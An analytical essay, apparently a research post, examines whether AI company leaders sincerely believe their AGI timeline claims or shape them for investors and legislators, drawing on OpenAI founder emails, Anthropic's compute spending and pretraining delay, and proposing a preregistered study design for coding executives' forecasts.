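| July 2017 | Sutskever | Musk and Brockman | AGI possible from about 2023–25 | Chips, staff and capital |
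| January 2018 | Brockman | Musk, with copies to Sutskever, Altman and others | He and Sutskever could convince people that AGI was possible by early 2028 | Musk's support for a major expansion |

Musk's email suggests that he at least partly believes his short horizons. Ten weeks earlier, he and Altman had drafted the opening paragraphs of OpenAI's launch announcement. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes those drafts, which named no date and called the outcome "uncertain". In the email, he gave his co-founders a horizon of two or three years, similar to those he has since given in public. But he had a reason to exaggerate. He wrote in the same email that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors" and that he wanted the company to have "a high sense of urgency". The email is therefore weak to moderate evidence that he was sincere.

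Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, thought that in "as little as four years" computers would be fast enough for each overnight experiment to have "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm. He expected researchers to find that algorithm within another two to four years, which puts the date between mid-2023 and mid-2025. He also asked for about eight times as many chips, more than three times as many staff by 2020, and eventually "large amounts of capital". Musk was OpenAI's main funder, so a near date helped Sutskever's case for these resources.

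The shorter deadlines in Sutskever's emails are moderate evidence that he sincerely believed his AGI dates. He promised that by the end of August OpenAI would "completely solve" the problem of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool an AI system. Eight days later he wrote that a physical robot hand would solve a Rubik's cube in September. OpenAI missed both deadlines, and in December 2018 Altman was still planning to demonstrate the cube early the next year. Sutskever was clearly too optimistic, but someone who was knowingly exaggerating would probably have avoided promises that his funder could check within two months.

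Brockman's email is the best evidence here for the strategic-messaging hypothesis. Under the heading "Fundraising", he told Musk that he and Sutskever could "convince reputable people that AGI can really happen" within ten years. He added that those people were willing to donate and had a "very large appetite" for investing. OpenAI's leaders therefore knew by January 2018 that people who believed in a near date would offer them money.

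That is strong evidence of a motive but weak evidence of insincerity. Sutskever had given Musk a range of 2023 to 2025, and six months later the potential donors heard that AGI could arrive by early 2028. If the founders had been shortening their timeline for outsiders, the donors should have heard the nearer date. Both claims could also have come from the same belief.

Executives can be less candid in private messages than they seem. In September 2017, ten weeks after Sutskever sent Musk his AGI dates, he and Brockman admitted to Musk and Altman that they had hidden their concerns about the planned for-profit company because they feared losing the two men as partners. "We did not speak our full truth during the negotiation," they wrote. They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had driven their decisions, and they asked Altman whether AGI was truly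 his primary motivation.

The parties to a lawsuit also choose which messages to use, so the published emails are not a random sample. Altman wrote none of the three emails in the table, although critics question his dates more than Sutskever's. Emails from 2016 to 2018 are also weak evidence of whether Altman or Brockman believes what he says now.

### Choosing what outsiders would hear

In the same correspondence, OpenAI's founders discussed how to fit other messages to their audiences. Brockman wrote in November 2015 that the launch announcement mostly needed to appeal to the researchers they wanted to hire. Musk preferred one version for the general public and a longer, more technical one for recruits. He also wanted to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He insisted that the larger figure was real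 and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. KTVU reports that Musk himself invested $38 million in OpenAI in its first years.

The founders also had more than one reason for sharing their research. In January 2016, Sutskever told Musk, Altman and Brockman that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was right for the time being "for recruitment purposes". In March, in a draft answer to a Wired fact-checker, Brockman acknowledged that giving away research was the best approach in the short term but might not be later. He justified the policy by its benefit to the world and did not mention recruitment.

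Coleman's oil companies adjusted their emphasis similarly. The OpenAI exchange is only weak evidence for strategic messaging about timelines because it is not about dates. But it suggests that researchers should look for what executives leave out, since executives may omit facts more often than they invent them.

### What employees and departing staff believe

An anonymous staff survey would avoid some of the problems with emails, because the people answering would not be asking anyone for money. The journalist Karen Hao reported in 2020 that OpenAI had surveyed its employees about their AGI timelines. A survey like that can show whether an executive's public date is far from what informed colleagues expect. This one is now mainly of historical interest, because OpenAI ran it before releasing ChatGPT and before hiring most of its present staff. People who expect AGI soon are also more likely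 to join OpenAI, so early dates from its staff would be only slight evidence that its executives sincerely believe their own.

People who leave have less reason to repeat the company's message, especially if they give up shares. If short timelines were mainly a sales pitch, departing staff should give later dates than executives. The best-known departures over safety don't fit that prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2027. He was prepared to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth to remain free to criticise the company, although OpenAI later let him keep them. Martindale reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warned that AI could "kill us all" by 2030. 字母榜 attributes that fear to his colleagues rather than to Coxon himself. Either way, people inside Anthropic were taking a date before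 2030 seriously.

These departures are moderate evidence that some staff sincerely believe in short timelines, but weaker evidence that their bosses do. They are also a biased sample, because people who resign in alarm make the news, and such alarm usually requires thinking that powerful AI is near. An employee who had decided that AGI was decades away would probably leave quietly for another job, though LeCun is a prominent exception.

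Leaving their companies does not seem to have changed Kokotajlo's or LeCun's mind. Kokotajlo already expected AGI to arrive soon before he resigned, and LeCun had doubted large language models for years before he left Meta. To find out whether leaving usually lengthens timelines, a researcher would need forecasts from the same people before and after they left.

Giving up shares is also ambiguous evidence of when someone expects AGI. An employee who expects it soon should also expect the shares to become very valuable, which makes giving them up a bigger sacrifice. But an employee who thinks everyone may be dead by 2030 has less use for the money.

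### Buying compute for a date that may be wrong

AI companies spend most visibly on compute, the computing power needed to train and run their models. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion in October 2026, when the company had $131 billion on hand. The commitments equal about twelve years of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Spread over five years, for example, they would cost $160 billion a year, more than twice that revenue.

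Those contracts would be very expensive if growth stopped, so they are evidence that Anthropic's leaders expect a lot of growth. They are much weaker evidence that those leaders expect powerful AI by a particular date. A company that expected AI to remain a very good programming assistant might sign the same contracts because it thought sales would keep doubling, or because it feared running short of chips while its rivals had plenty. And most of the money came from investors, who would bear most of the loss if the executives were wrong.

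In the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (Patel), from early 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel he had a roughly 50/50 hunch that a "country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive within one to two years, or maybe three. Patel asked why, in that case, Anthropic was buying less compute than some competitors. Patel said he would happily pay $5 trillion to run a real country of geniuses, and that Amodei's caution seemed to fit someone who thought AI was about ten years from generating trillions of dollars.

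Amodei answered that he was less sure about the revenue than about the technology. Customers take time to adopt very capable AI, so the trillions in revenue might come one or two years after the technology, or even five, though he doubted it would take that long. A company has to reserve data centres a year or two ahead. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and had reached roughly $10 billion. At that pace it would be $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and he could order $1 trillion a year of compute to match. But if revenue then came to only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy.

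A simplified example, which ignores all costs except compute, shows what being wrong by a year can cost. Suppose a company has $130 billion in cash, about what Anthropic held in October, and signs a five-year contract for compute. Each $1 of compute can support $1.50 of sales if there is enough demand, a ratio from one of Amodei's illustrations. Customers will spend $90 billion a year before powerful AI arrives and $900 billion a year afterwards. The company expects powerful AI to arrive just as the contract starts, but it arrives a year later.

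| Compute bought per year | Result in the year of waiting | Cash at the end of that year | Profit in each later year | Five-year total if the company survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | +$30 billion | $160 billion | $30 billion | +$150 billion |
| $200 billion | −$110 billion | $20 billion | $100 billion | +$290 billion |
| $600 billion | −$510 billion | −$380 billion | $300 billion | +$690 billion |

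The largest purchase earns the most over five years, even if the forecast date is off by a year. But to survive the first year, the company would have to raise another $380 billion from lenders who had just seen its forecast fail. With the $200 billion purchase, it can survive one bad year but not two. Only the $60 billion purchase is safe no matter when powerful AI arrives.

Amodei's restraint is therefore compatible with his dates, since someone can think a date is likely and still refuse to risk the company on it. In the example, a company that buys $200 billion of compute a year needs its date to be right to within about a year, while one that buys $60 billion isn't relying on a date at all. A sincere but uncertain forecaster might well buy an amount in between.

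Amodei's explanation is weak because it is consistent with almost any level of spending. If revenue might follow powerful AI by one year or by five, a small purchase in 2026 fits a date of 2027 about as well as a date of 2035. He did make a more testable prediction when he said it was hard to see how AI revenue would not reach trillions of dollars before 2030.

Amodei also argued that the industry was already buying as much compute as his dates implied. He estimated that it was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and tripling that every year, which would bring it to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10–15 billion per gigawatt, that would cost $3–4.5 trillion a year. But this total depends on many companies' decisions and on the tripling continuing, so it is poor evidence of what he believes.

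Executives who buy more compute do not always believe their dates more firmly. Amodei said he had the impression that some competitors had not "written down the spreadsheet" and were spending because it "sounds cool". He has an interest in making his rivals look reckless, but if he is right, ranking executives by compute spending would partly rank them by carelessness. Overall, compute commitments only weakly support the sincere-belief hypothesis.

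### The numbers investors saw

A revenue projection can imply a date for powerful AI, because a company that expected such AI in 2027 should expect its sales to jump soon afterwards. Anthropic had told investors that it planned to be profitable from 2028. Patel found this odd, since Amodei expected the "country of geniuses" around 2028. A company that believed in that date might be expected to reinvest everything it earned in more compute.

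Amodei replied that profit in this industry depends largely on errors in predicting demand. A company that orders too little compute sells nearly all of it to customers and makes a profit, while one that orders too much loses money but has plenty of compute left for research. He called the 2028 projection "our attempt to do the best we can with investors", and said Anthropic could be profitable as early as 2026 if revenue grew fast enough.

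Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Its year-end target of $110 billion in annual revenue was close to the tenfold growth that Amodei had considered too risky to bet on. The projection it gave investors was therefore about two years too pessimistic about profit, whereas hype would have made it too optimistic. This is modest evidence against strategic messaging, although a company can also benefit from setting a low target and beating it.

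Anthropic's estimate of its potential market was much less cautious. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company was advertising a $30 trillion market as it prepared to sell shares. In the podcast interview, Patel put all human wages at around $50 trillion a year, so a $30 trillion market makes sense only if AI can do a large share of the world's work. But the figure has no date, and an investor could accept it whether she expected powerful AI in 2027 or 2047, so it favours neither hypothesis about timelines.

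Karpf contrasts the sales pitch with Amodei's call for a slowdown, and points out that the company asking everyone to slow down was winning the race. Amodei had addressed a similar charge in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had always told the public about AI's risks and argued for regulation, even when this led to accusations of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture (shaping rules to suit itself). Anthropic's warnings began well before the share sale, which supports their sincerity but leaves unexplained why a company that wanted to go slower was telling investors about a $30 trillion market.

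### Executives' own money

How executives use their own money should be better evidence of their beliefs than how they use their investors'. In a private email to Altman in November 2015, Musk wrote that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term threat to humanity's existence, "action should follow belief". He offered to give OpenAI as much time as would be useful, even if that took time away from SpaceX and Tesla.

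Musk's later actions are harder to reconcile with that promise. *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* includes a June 2017 email in which Musk says he has hired the researcher Andrej Karpathy away from OpenAI for Tesla. In August, Musk's money manager, with his approval, withheld the usual quarterly donation of $5 million while Musk was negotiating for control of OpenAI. Someone who thought AGI was near might well have cared a great deal about who controlled it, so his conduct is consistent with both a sincere belief and an ordinary struggle for power.

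Sutskever considered a more convincing sacrifice. In September 2017, he and Brockman sent Musk a plan in which the founders would invest their own money in the for-profit company. Sutskever could invest more than $2.5 million if he borrowed from Altman or Brockman against stock he owned. Musk rejected the plan, so Sutskever never had to follow through. Still, his willingness to borrow for the investment is moderate evidence that he believed in what he was building. It is weaker evidence that he believed his AGI date, because he and Brockman had also hoped for a financial return within two or three years, well before 2023.

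Share sales could be evidence in the other direction. An executive who privately expected AGI much later than he said would want to sell while buyers still believed the nearer date. Existing shareholders sold alongside Anthropic in its November 2026 listing, but those sales favour neither hypothesis by themselves. They matter here only if the sellers included the people making timeline claims and those people sold a large part of their shares. After years at a private company, people also have ordinary reasons to sell, such as buying a house or not wanting all their savings in one company. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's founders keep much of their control through a special class of share, so they could probably sell many of their other shares without losing power.

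### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after trading in Anthropic's shares began, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which he put the delay at six weeks or more, from November to January. He said that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment (making the model behave as intended) first, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment and other projects from teams that make its models more capable.

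Critics thought the delay would achieve very little. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded. The group estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though it thought this estimate was slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining waits.

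Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research until 14 days after training it. Lifland expected this to matter more, postponing the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI was speeding up that research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They used the same group's model, so the two estimates are not independent.

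The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) was harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he called the 14-day promise so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic volunteered for less than a quarter of the minimum he wants.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He and the critics are mostly measuring different things. The AI Futures Project estimated how much later dangerous AI would arrive, while Amodei described what Anthropic might lose by the delay. A company could lose half of a three-month lead and barely change when dangerous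 AI arrives. Anthropic's potential loss matters more for testing whether Amodei believes what he says.

The delay may have cost Anthropic little. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Share prices move for many reasons, and one morning's rise is weak evidence, but an insincere executive might also make a decision that investors reward. The delay could also help Anthropic hire. Amodei writes in his essay that many recruits joined because of the company's responsible practices, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Moving 100 staff is harder to dismiss as publicity, although models that behave as intended are also easier to sell.

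The announcement went further than the prospectus, which Mowshowitz had read as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. A sceptic might reply that the company waited until it had sold its shares to say otherwise.

The delay is weak evidence of sincere belief in the dates, and better evidence of a belief about danger. An executive who expected powerful AI in 2040 would have little reason to hold back a model in 2026 until it was better aligned, but one who expected it in 2028 might act much like one who expected it in 2031. A six-month delay while competitors kept training would be far more persuasive because, by Amodei's account, Anthropic could lose its entire lead.

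## What study and what records would separate belief from messaging?

Two coders could use public transcripts and a plan written in advance to test whether AI executives give different audiences different dates. Finding out whether the executives believe those dates is harder because it depends on records that companies mostly keep private.

### Why the existing lists won't do

Several websites already collect predictions about AI, but sorting a list of failed predictions by audience wouldn't show how often anyone's predictions fail. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 44 statements by 30 people whose deadlines had passed unmet by 28 August 2026. Musk made six of them, and Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg made two each. Keenable grades only the deadline and scope, "never motives", and labels its doubtful cases. Because the list includes only failures, it doesn't show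 how many predictions each person made, and Musk's six misses would be far more damning out of seven predictions than out of sixty.

Collecting only failed predictions can also hide the shift a researcher is looking for. Suppose that in January 2025 an executive makes ten claims to investors and ten to legislators, each with a horizon of either one year or five. Six of the claims to investors have the one-year horizon, but only two of the claims to legislators do. The average horizon is 31 months for investors and 50 for legislators, a gap of 19 months. By August 2026 only the one-year claims have expired. If all of them missed, a list of failures contains six claims to investors and two to legislators, and the average horizon is 12 months for both, so the 19-month gap disappears.

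The same rule creates a false trend toward shorter horizons. A claim from January 2025 can appear on Keenable's list only if its horizon was under about 20 months, while a claim from 2016 could have had a horizon of ten years. A reader might wrongly conclude that predicted timelines got shorter as AI companies raised more money.

Collections that include correct predictions as well as failed ones are better. In *2025 in AI predictions*, jessicata grades both kinds and finds that most of the expired predictions overestimated AI. But jessicata calls the list a convenience sample, prefers near-term claims because they are quicker to evaluate, and points out that people who make notable near-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI.

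People can disagree about whether a prediction came true even when they have the exact quotation. In 2025 Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. jessicata marked this false "in the relevant sense", arguing that the number of lines was not a relevant measure. A commenter replied that lines were a fairly natural way to measure code. A test of audience effects avoids this dispute because it compares executives' predictions with each other, which doesn't require judging whether they came true.

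Other collections leave out the claims that such a test needs most. FutureSearch includes only people who have published at least two precise forecasts, which excludes anyone who stays vague. Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard* notes unfalsifiable predictions but doesn't score them, although the cheap-talk model predicts that a speaker with a large stake will be vague. Frontier Voices sorts its statements by type of source (YouTube, blogs, podcasts, interviews, conferences and news) but has no category for filings, hearings or earnings calls. A researcher could use these collections to find leads but would have to build a new sample.

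### Sampling occasions instead of quotations

The study could start with a list of occasions on which executives spoke, whether or not they mentioned a date. This is fairer than searching for "Altman AGI prediction", which finds the remarks that journalists thought worth repeating. The list could cover every hearing, earnings call, investor event, conference talk and interview of more than 30 minutes since January 2023 at which a chief executive, co-founder or policy head of a leading AI company spoke. The researcher then draws the same number of occasions at random for each audience, reads each transcript in full, and includes occasions with no timeline claim in the data.

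Collectors need to read sources in full because they easily miss predictions of later dates. AI Impacts (2015) describes a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. An early dataset counted Kurzweil's "yes" as a prediction but ignored Kapor's "no". An executive who tells a senator "not in the next five years" has made a timeline claim, just like one who tells an investor "within five years". A study that recorded only the claim to the investor would miss the reassurances that critics suspect executives of giving to legislators.

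The rule for repeated claims also has to suit the question. To build AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, researchers cut an older collection of 95 predictions to 65, partly by removing predictions made within ten years of another by the same person. That makes sense for studying what a whole field thinks, but it would delete nearly everything in a study of four or five executives, which should remove only repeat reports of the same remark.

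Two weeks is about the longest gap that makes sense for matched comparisons. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* shows how fast the evidence can change. When its survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time took a person about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May the evaluator METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. An honest executive could have given quite different dates before and after that result. The institute's repeated surveys could also help a researcher estimate how much of a change in executives' dates comes from public news.

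### The coding sheet

Coders fill in one sheet for each claim. The example is the opening statement Jack Clark of Anthropic gave to a House committee in June 2025.

| Field | Rule | Clark's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Name, and whether the claim is personal or the company's | Jack Clark, for Anthropic |
| Day | When the speaker said it, not when someone printed it | Day of the hearing, June 2025 |
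| Audience | Main listener, and who else could hear | House committee; also the public |
| Occasion | Who chose the date, and who raised the subject | The committee; Clark |
| Request | What the company wanted from this audience | A federal framework and safety tests |
| Milestone | The speaker's own words | "Powerful AI" |
| Kind of date | "Possible by", "likely by" or "not before" | Possible by |
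| Date | Earliest and latest month | October 2026 to March 2027 |
| Probability | Only if the speaker gave a number | None |
| Hedges and conditions | Copied word for word | "Could be buildable" |
| Source | Recording, transcript, press quotation, summary or translation | Transcript |

Clark said "late 2026 or early 2027", so the coders need a written rule that "late" means the last three months of a year and "early" means the first three. Under that rule, his horizon is 16 to 21 months.

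Vague dates need additional rules. Armstrong used a midpoint rule but still had to make a judgement call on phrases like "within thirty years". AI Impacts objected that the rule could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart, although people probably mean much the same by both. AI Impacts recorded the year by which a person implied that AI was more likely than not to arrive, and also the latest year for which they implied it was less likely than not, as in "AI will not be here by 2080".

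AI Impacts' method also doesn't handle claims such as "could come as early as 2026," which give no date by which AI is more likely than not. Many of Anthropic's claims take this form, so the sheet has a "possible by" category. Analysts should compare "possible by" dates only with each other, and they should run the main test under both the midpoint rule and AI Impacts' rule. If the gap between audiences appears under only one of them, the choice of rule may have created it. Coders should record phrases such as "very close" and "in sight" as undated, since they would have to invent any date they assigned. Analysts can then compare the share of undated claims across audiences.

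Changing definitions are a bigger problem. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong treated dates for partial AI or superintelligence as dates for human-level AI when the predictor gave no other date. He had few of either, in about equal numbers, so the errors would roughly cancel. They would not cancel if executives promised AGI to one audience and superintelligence to another. Separate coders who see only the speaker's definition should therefore sort the milestones by difficulty. The main test compares dates only within one level of difficulty and starts a new series when a speaker redefines a term. A second test checks whether the choice of milestone depends on the audience, as it did when Anthropic told investors about automating the economy and senators about biological weapons.

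Hedges are hard to count because a word list can miss common ones. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026), a study of inflation forecasts, subtracts the number of certainty words from the number of hedging words and divides by the length of the text. Its 21 hedging terms include "could", "might" and "if", but not "probably" or "I think", so Altman's "I think AGI will probably get developed during this president's term" would score zero. A study of executives would need its own list, made from transcripts outside the sample.

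Each column also needs a written definition, to prevent mistakes like the misread spreadsheet column Grace found in Armstrong and Sotala's work. Ten years after that correction, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still repeated the finding that expert and non-expert predictions were indistinguishable.

### Can the coders be blind?

A coder who knows that Altman was talking to investors may read a vague phrase as an early date. So one researcher should extract the passages from the transcripts and remove the names, the audience and the day. Two coders should then code the passages separately, with a third person settling disagreements, and the study should publish both original sets of codes. Armstrong set a good precedent by releasing a copy of his data without his own date estimates and asking others to choose their criteria before using it.

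Masking names does not reliably hide the speaker. "A country of geniuses in a datacenter" identifies Amodei to anyone who follows AI. Language models are even harder to blind than people. In *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?*, Efe, Sapra and Ahmed (2026) gave a model 327 earnings-call transcripts with the names masked, and it identified the exact company in 66% of them. They also used the model to predict which companies would later have to correct their accounts. It scored 0.665 with the whole masked transcript and 0.651 with only the company's name and the date of the call, where 0.5 is chance.

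Heavier masking can also remove context that coders need. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) starts from the idea that names and numbers can provide such context. A coder can't date "during this president's term" without knowing which president is meant. The person who prepares the passages could first convert such phrases into calendar dates and publish the conversions. After coding each passage, the coders should also guess the speaker and audience. If the gap between audiences appears only in passages where they guessed correctly, their expectations may have produced it.

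### Coding by language model

Language models can process thousands of hours of podcasts and give almost the same answer every time, but consistent answers can still be inaccurate. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina ran their model over the European consultation texts five times, and the runs agreed at above 0.994 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Yet the scores barely matched the same respondents' survey answers. The model's scores for concern about rights were about as closely related to respondents' answers on explainability (0.16) as to their answers on rights (0.18), so the model may have measured how much concern a text expressed in general.

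A model used to score how soon a speaker expects AGI could likewise end up scoring how much the speaker talks about AGI, and running it again would repeat the mistake. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina don't treat the survey answers as the truth either, but they needed some check outside the model to see the difference. In a study of timelines, the obvious check is to have human coders read the same passages.

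Small errors in labels can also change a study's conclusion. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the most capable models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. By choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt, a researcher could have produced a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses where there was no real effect.

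Today's models are much better than those, and Baumann and colleagues found that better models caused fewer errors. But accuracy on the labelling task explained only 8% of the variation in the risk of error. The best predictor was closeness to the threshold of statistical significance, and results near it had error rates of about 70%. A study of a handful of executives could easily produce results near that threshold.

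It is practical to have a model search the transcripts and people code what it finds. Baumann and colleagues found that 100 human labels protected against false positives better than 100,000 model labels, and a test of executives needs at most a few hundred labels. People should also read some of the transcripts in full to see what the search missed.

### How many claims are enough?

Suppose a researcher wants to detect a 12-month difference between the horizons that investors and legislators hear, and that claims to each audience have a standard deviation of 18 months. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of claims needed for each audience is:

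n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (18 ÷ 12)² ≈ 35.3

So the study needs about 36 claims per audience. Detecting a smaller difference takes many more, about 140 for a difference of six months. The study would also need about 140 if claims vary by 36 months instead of 18, which is possible given how far Hassabis's dates have moved.

The formula treats every claim as independent, but executives make claims in bursts. If claims come in groups of three with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the number of claims needed doubles (1 + (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 2), to about 72 per audience.

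The best argument for matched comparisons is that correlation between the paired claims reduces the number of pairs needed. If the same executive speaks to both audiences in the same fortnight, his general optimism affects both claims and cancels out when the researcher subtracts one from the other. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two claims, about 18 pairs would be enough, although if all 18 came from Amodei, the result would apply only to him.

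Even 18 pairs may be out of reach for private pitches, since only one of the best-known claims comes from a pitch deck.

### A plan written in advance

Before anyone codes a claim, the researcher should publish a plan that gives the list of speakers and occasions, the coding rules, the direction in which messaging would shift claims for each audience, and the main test. If the study also covers timing, the plan should specify the event windows and the permutation test. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the choice of model and prompt as well.

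The plan should define what would count as a negative result. Efe and colleagues wrote down their rules before each stage of analysis, and called a result inconclusive if its margin of error included a meaningful effect. They also labelled as exploratory the comparisons they thought of after seeing their first results. In a study with 36 independent claims per audience, the margin of error would be about eight months either way. If legislators' dates came out five months later than investors', the true gap could be anywhere from three months earlier to 13 months later. The researcher could not claim to have found a shift, or rule out a shift of a year.

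### What each piece of evidence is worth

Neither a shift between audiences nor the absence of one would prove whether an executive is sincere. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely the evidence is if the executive is insincere than if they are sincere. Multiplying the odds of insincerity before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives the odds afterwards.

The probabilities below are illustrative, and the last column starts from even odds.

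| Evidence | Probability if sincere | Probability if messaging | Likelihood ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two audiences hear the same date | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.75 for sincerity | 64% sincere |
| A private document gives a much later date | 0.05 | 0.4 | 8 for messaging | 89% messaging |
| A full search finds no such document | 0.95 | 0.6 | 1.6 for sincerity | 61% sincere |

Matching public dates barely change the odds that an executive is messaging. A sincere executive will sometimes sound inconsistent, as Clark did within one morning, and a calculating one has good reason to keep his dates consistent because journalists compare them. A private document that predicts a much later date is far more informative, because a sincere executive would rarely have one. Finding one would raise an initial 10% estimate of the chance of messaging to about 47%.

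The ratio of 8 depends heavily on the 0.05 probability that a sincere company would have a cautious document. A finance department may plan for slow progress because planning for fast progress could bankrupt the company. If one sincere company in five had such a plan, the ratio would fall to 2. The document therefore has to be a forecast that the executive accepted.

Treating repeated matches as independent can also overstate the evidence for sincerity. Two independent matches would together favor sincerity by about 3 to 1. Anthropic gave the White House, the public and Congress nearly the same date within four months, but those claims probably came from one agreed message, so they are little more evidence than a single match.

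### The records that would help most

This ranking puts first the records that could move the odds furthest.

| Rank | Record | Who could release it | Why they might refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Internal forecasts | The company; for some forecasts, the EU's AI Office | Lawsuits if the dates contradict public claims; help to rivals |
| 2 | Board papers | The company; a court | The same, and directors may speak less freely afterwards |
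| 3 | Pitch decks | The company; investors who received them | Confidentiality terms; harm to the investors' own stakes |
| 4 | Sealed predictions | The executives who write them | A public record of error |
| 5 | Claims before and after a change of job or legal exposure | Mostly public already; former staff | Confidentiality terms; a stake in the old company |

The first records to seek are companies' internal forecasts, which are the closest thing to a written belief, especially if they give probabilities. The EU's voluntary code of practice for the most advanced AI models, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, already has signatories estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached. Signatories can give ranges or probabilities, and must explain their assumptions. When they revise the framework containing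 the estimates, they record what changed, why and when. Over a few years, this should produce a series of dated forecasts for each company.

These forecasts are imperfect evidence. Each company defines the risk level that serves as the milestone, and a company might give its regulator a late date to avoid attention. The code also lets companies draw on joint forecasts. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a meeting of signatories considered combining their estimates into an industry-wide view. If every company then cited the combined figure, its framework would reveal little about what its own leaders expect. EU confidentiality rules cover what companies send to the AI Office, but if the companies agreed, the office could compare the estimates with public claims and publish only the gap in months.

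Board papers rank second because directors can dismiss a chief executive and see much of the evidence the executive sees, so misleading them is risky. But some directors are also investors, and the executive may be pitching to them too. Outsiders have mostly seen such material when a court made it public, as in Musk's case against OpenAI. A company whose board papers matched the dates it gave publicly would gain credibility by releasing the papers, but its lawyers would probably object to setting a precedent.

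Pitch decks would fill the largest gap in the record. They rank third because they show what an executive told investors rather than what he believed. A researcher would need all the decks from a funding round, since the most striking ones are the most likely to leak. An investor who has since sold its stake would have the least to lose by sharing them.

A sealed prediction would be the fairest test if executives took it seriously. Each would write down probabilities for several milestones, and a university would keep them unopened until, say, 2029, so no investor or legislator could react to them in the meantime. But an executive who knows the envelope will be opened has a reason to make the sealed prediction match the public one. Sealing forecasts from many senior staff and later publishing them without names would reduce that pressure, as would a prize for accuracy. The university should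 also publish a list of the envelopes it holds, so that nobody can seal five predictions and reveal only the best. The main drawback is that the results would take years to arrive.

Claims from before and after a change in someone's circumstances are the easiest to collect now. But people who leave a company often have new interests, and they may leave because their views changed. A change in legal exposure is less confounded. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 and OpenAI has not yet listed, so a researcher could compare how Amodei's claims change after the listing with how Altman's change over the same months. A researcher could also compare the claims in successive versions of Anthropic's draft prospectuses, which are now public.

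### The believer with a stake

Suppose all these records became public and showed that an executive had given investors, senators and staff the same date, that the company's internal forecast supported it, and that the sealed envelope contained it too. We would have very strong reason to think he believed the date, but we still wouldn't know whether he believed it because of the evidence or because his company needed it to be true.

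Every record in the ranking compares what an executive says with what he believes. If the incentive has changed his belief, the two match, and the records barely help distinguish an impartial believer from a motivated one (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). Comparing his predicted dates with outsiders' helps only a little, because he may have expected AGI soon before he had any money at stake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also points out that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can push their errors in the same direction.

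A founder's stake in his company gives him a constant reason to believe in it. If that incentive instead rose and fell, as it might around funding rounds, a researcher could check whether his private belief changed with it. Nobody can run the experiment that would settle whether the stake shapes the belief. It would randomly assign one founder a fortune that depends on AGI and another a fixed salary, then ask both ten years later when they expect AGI.
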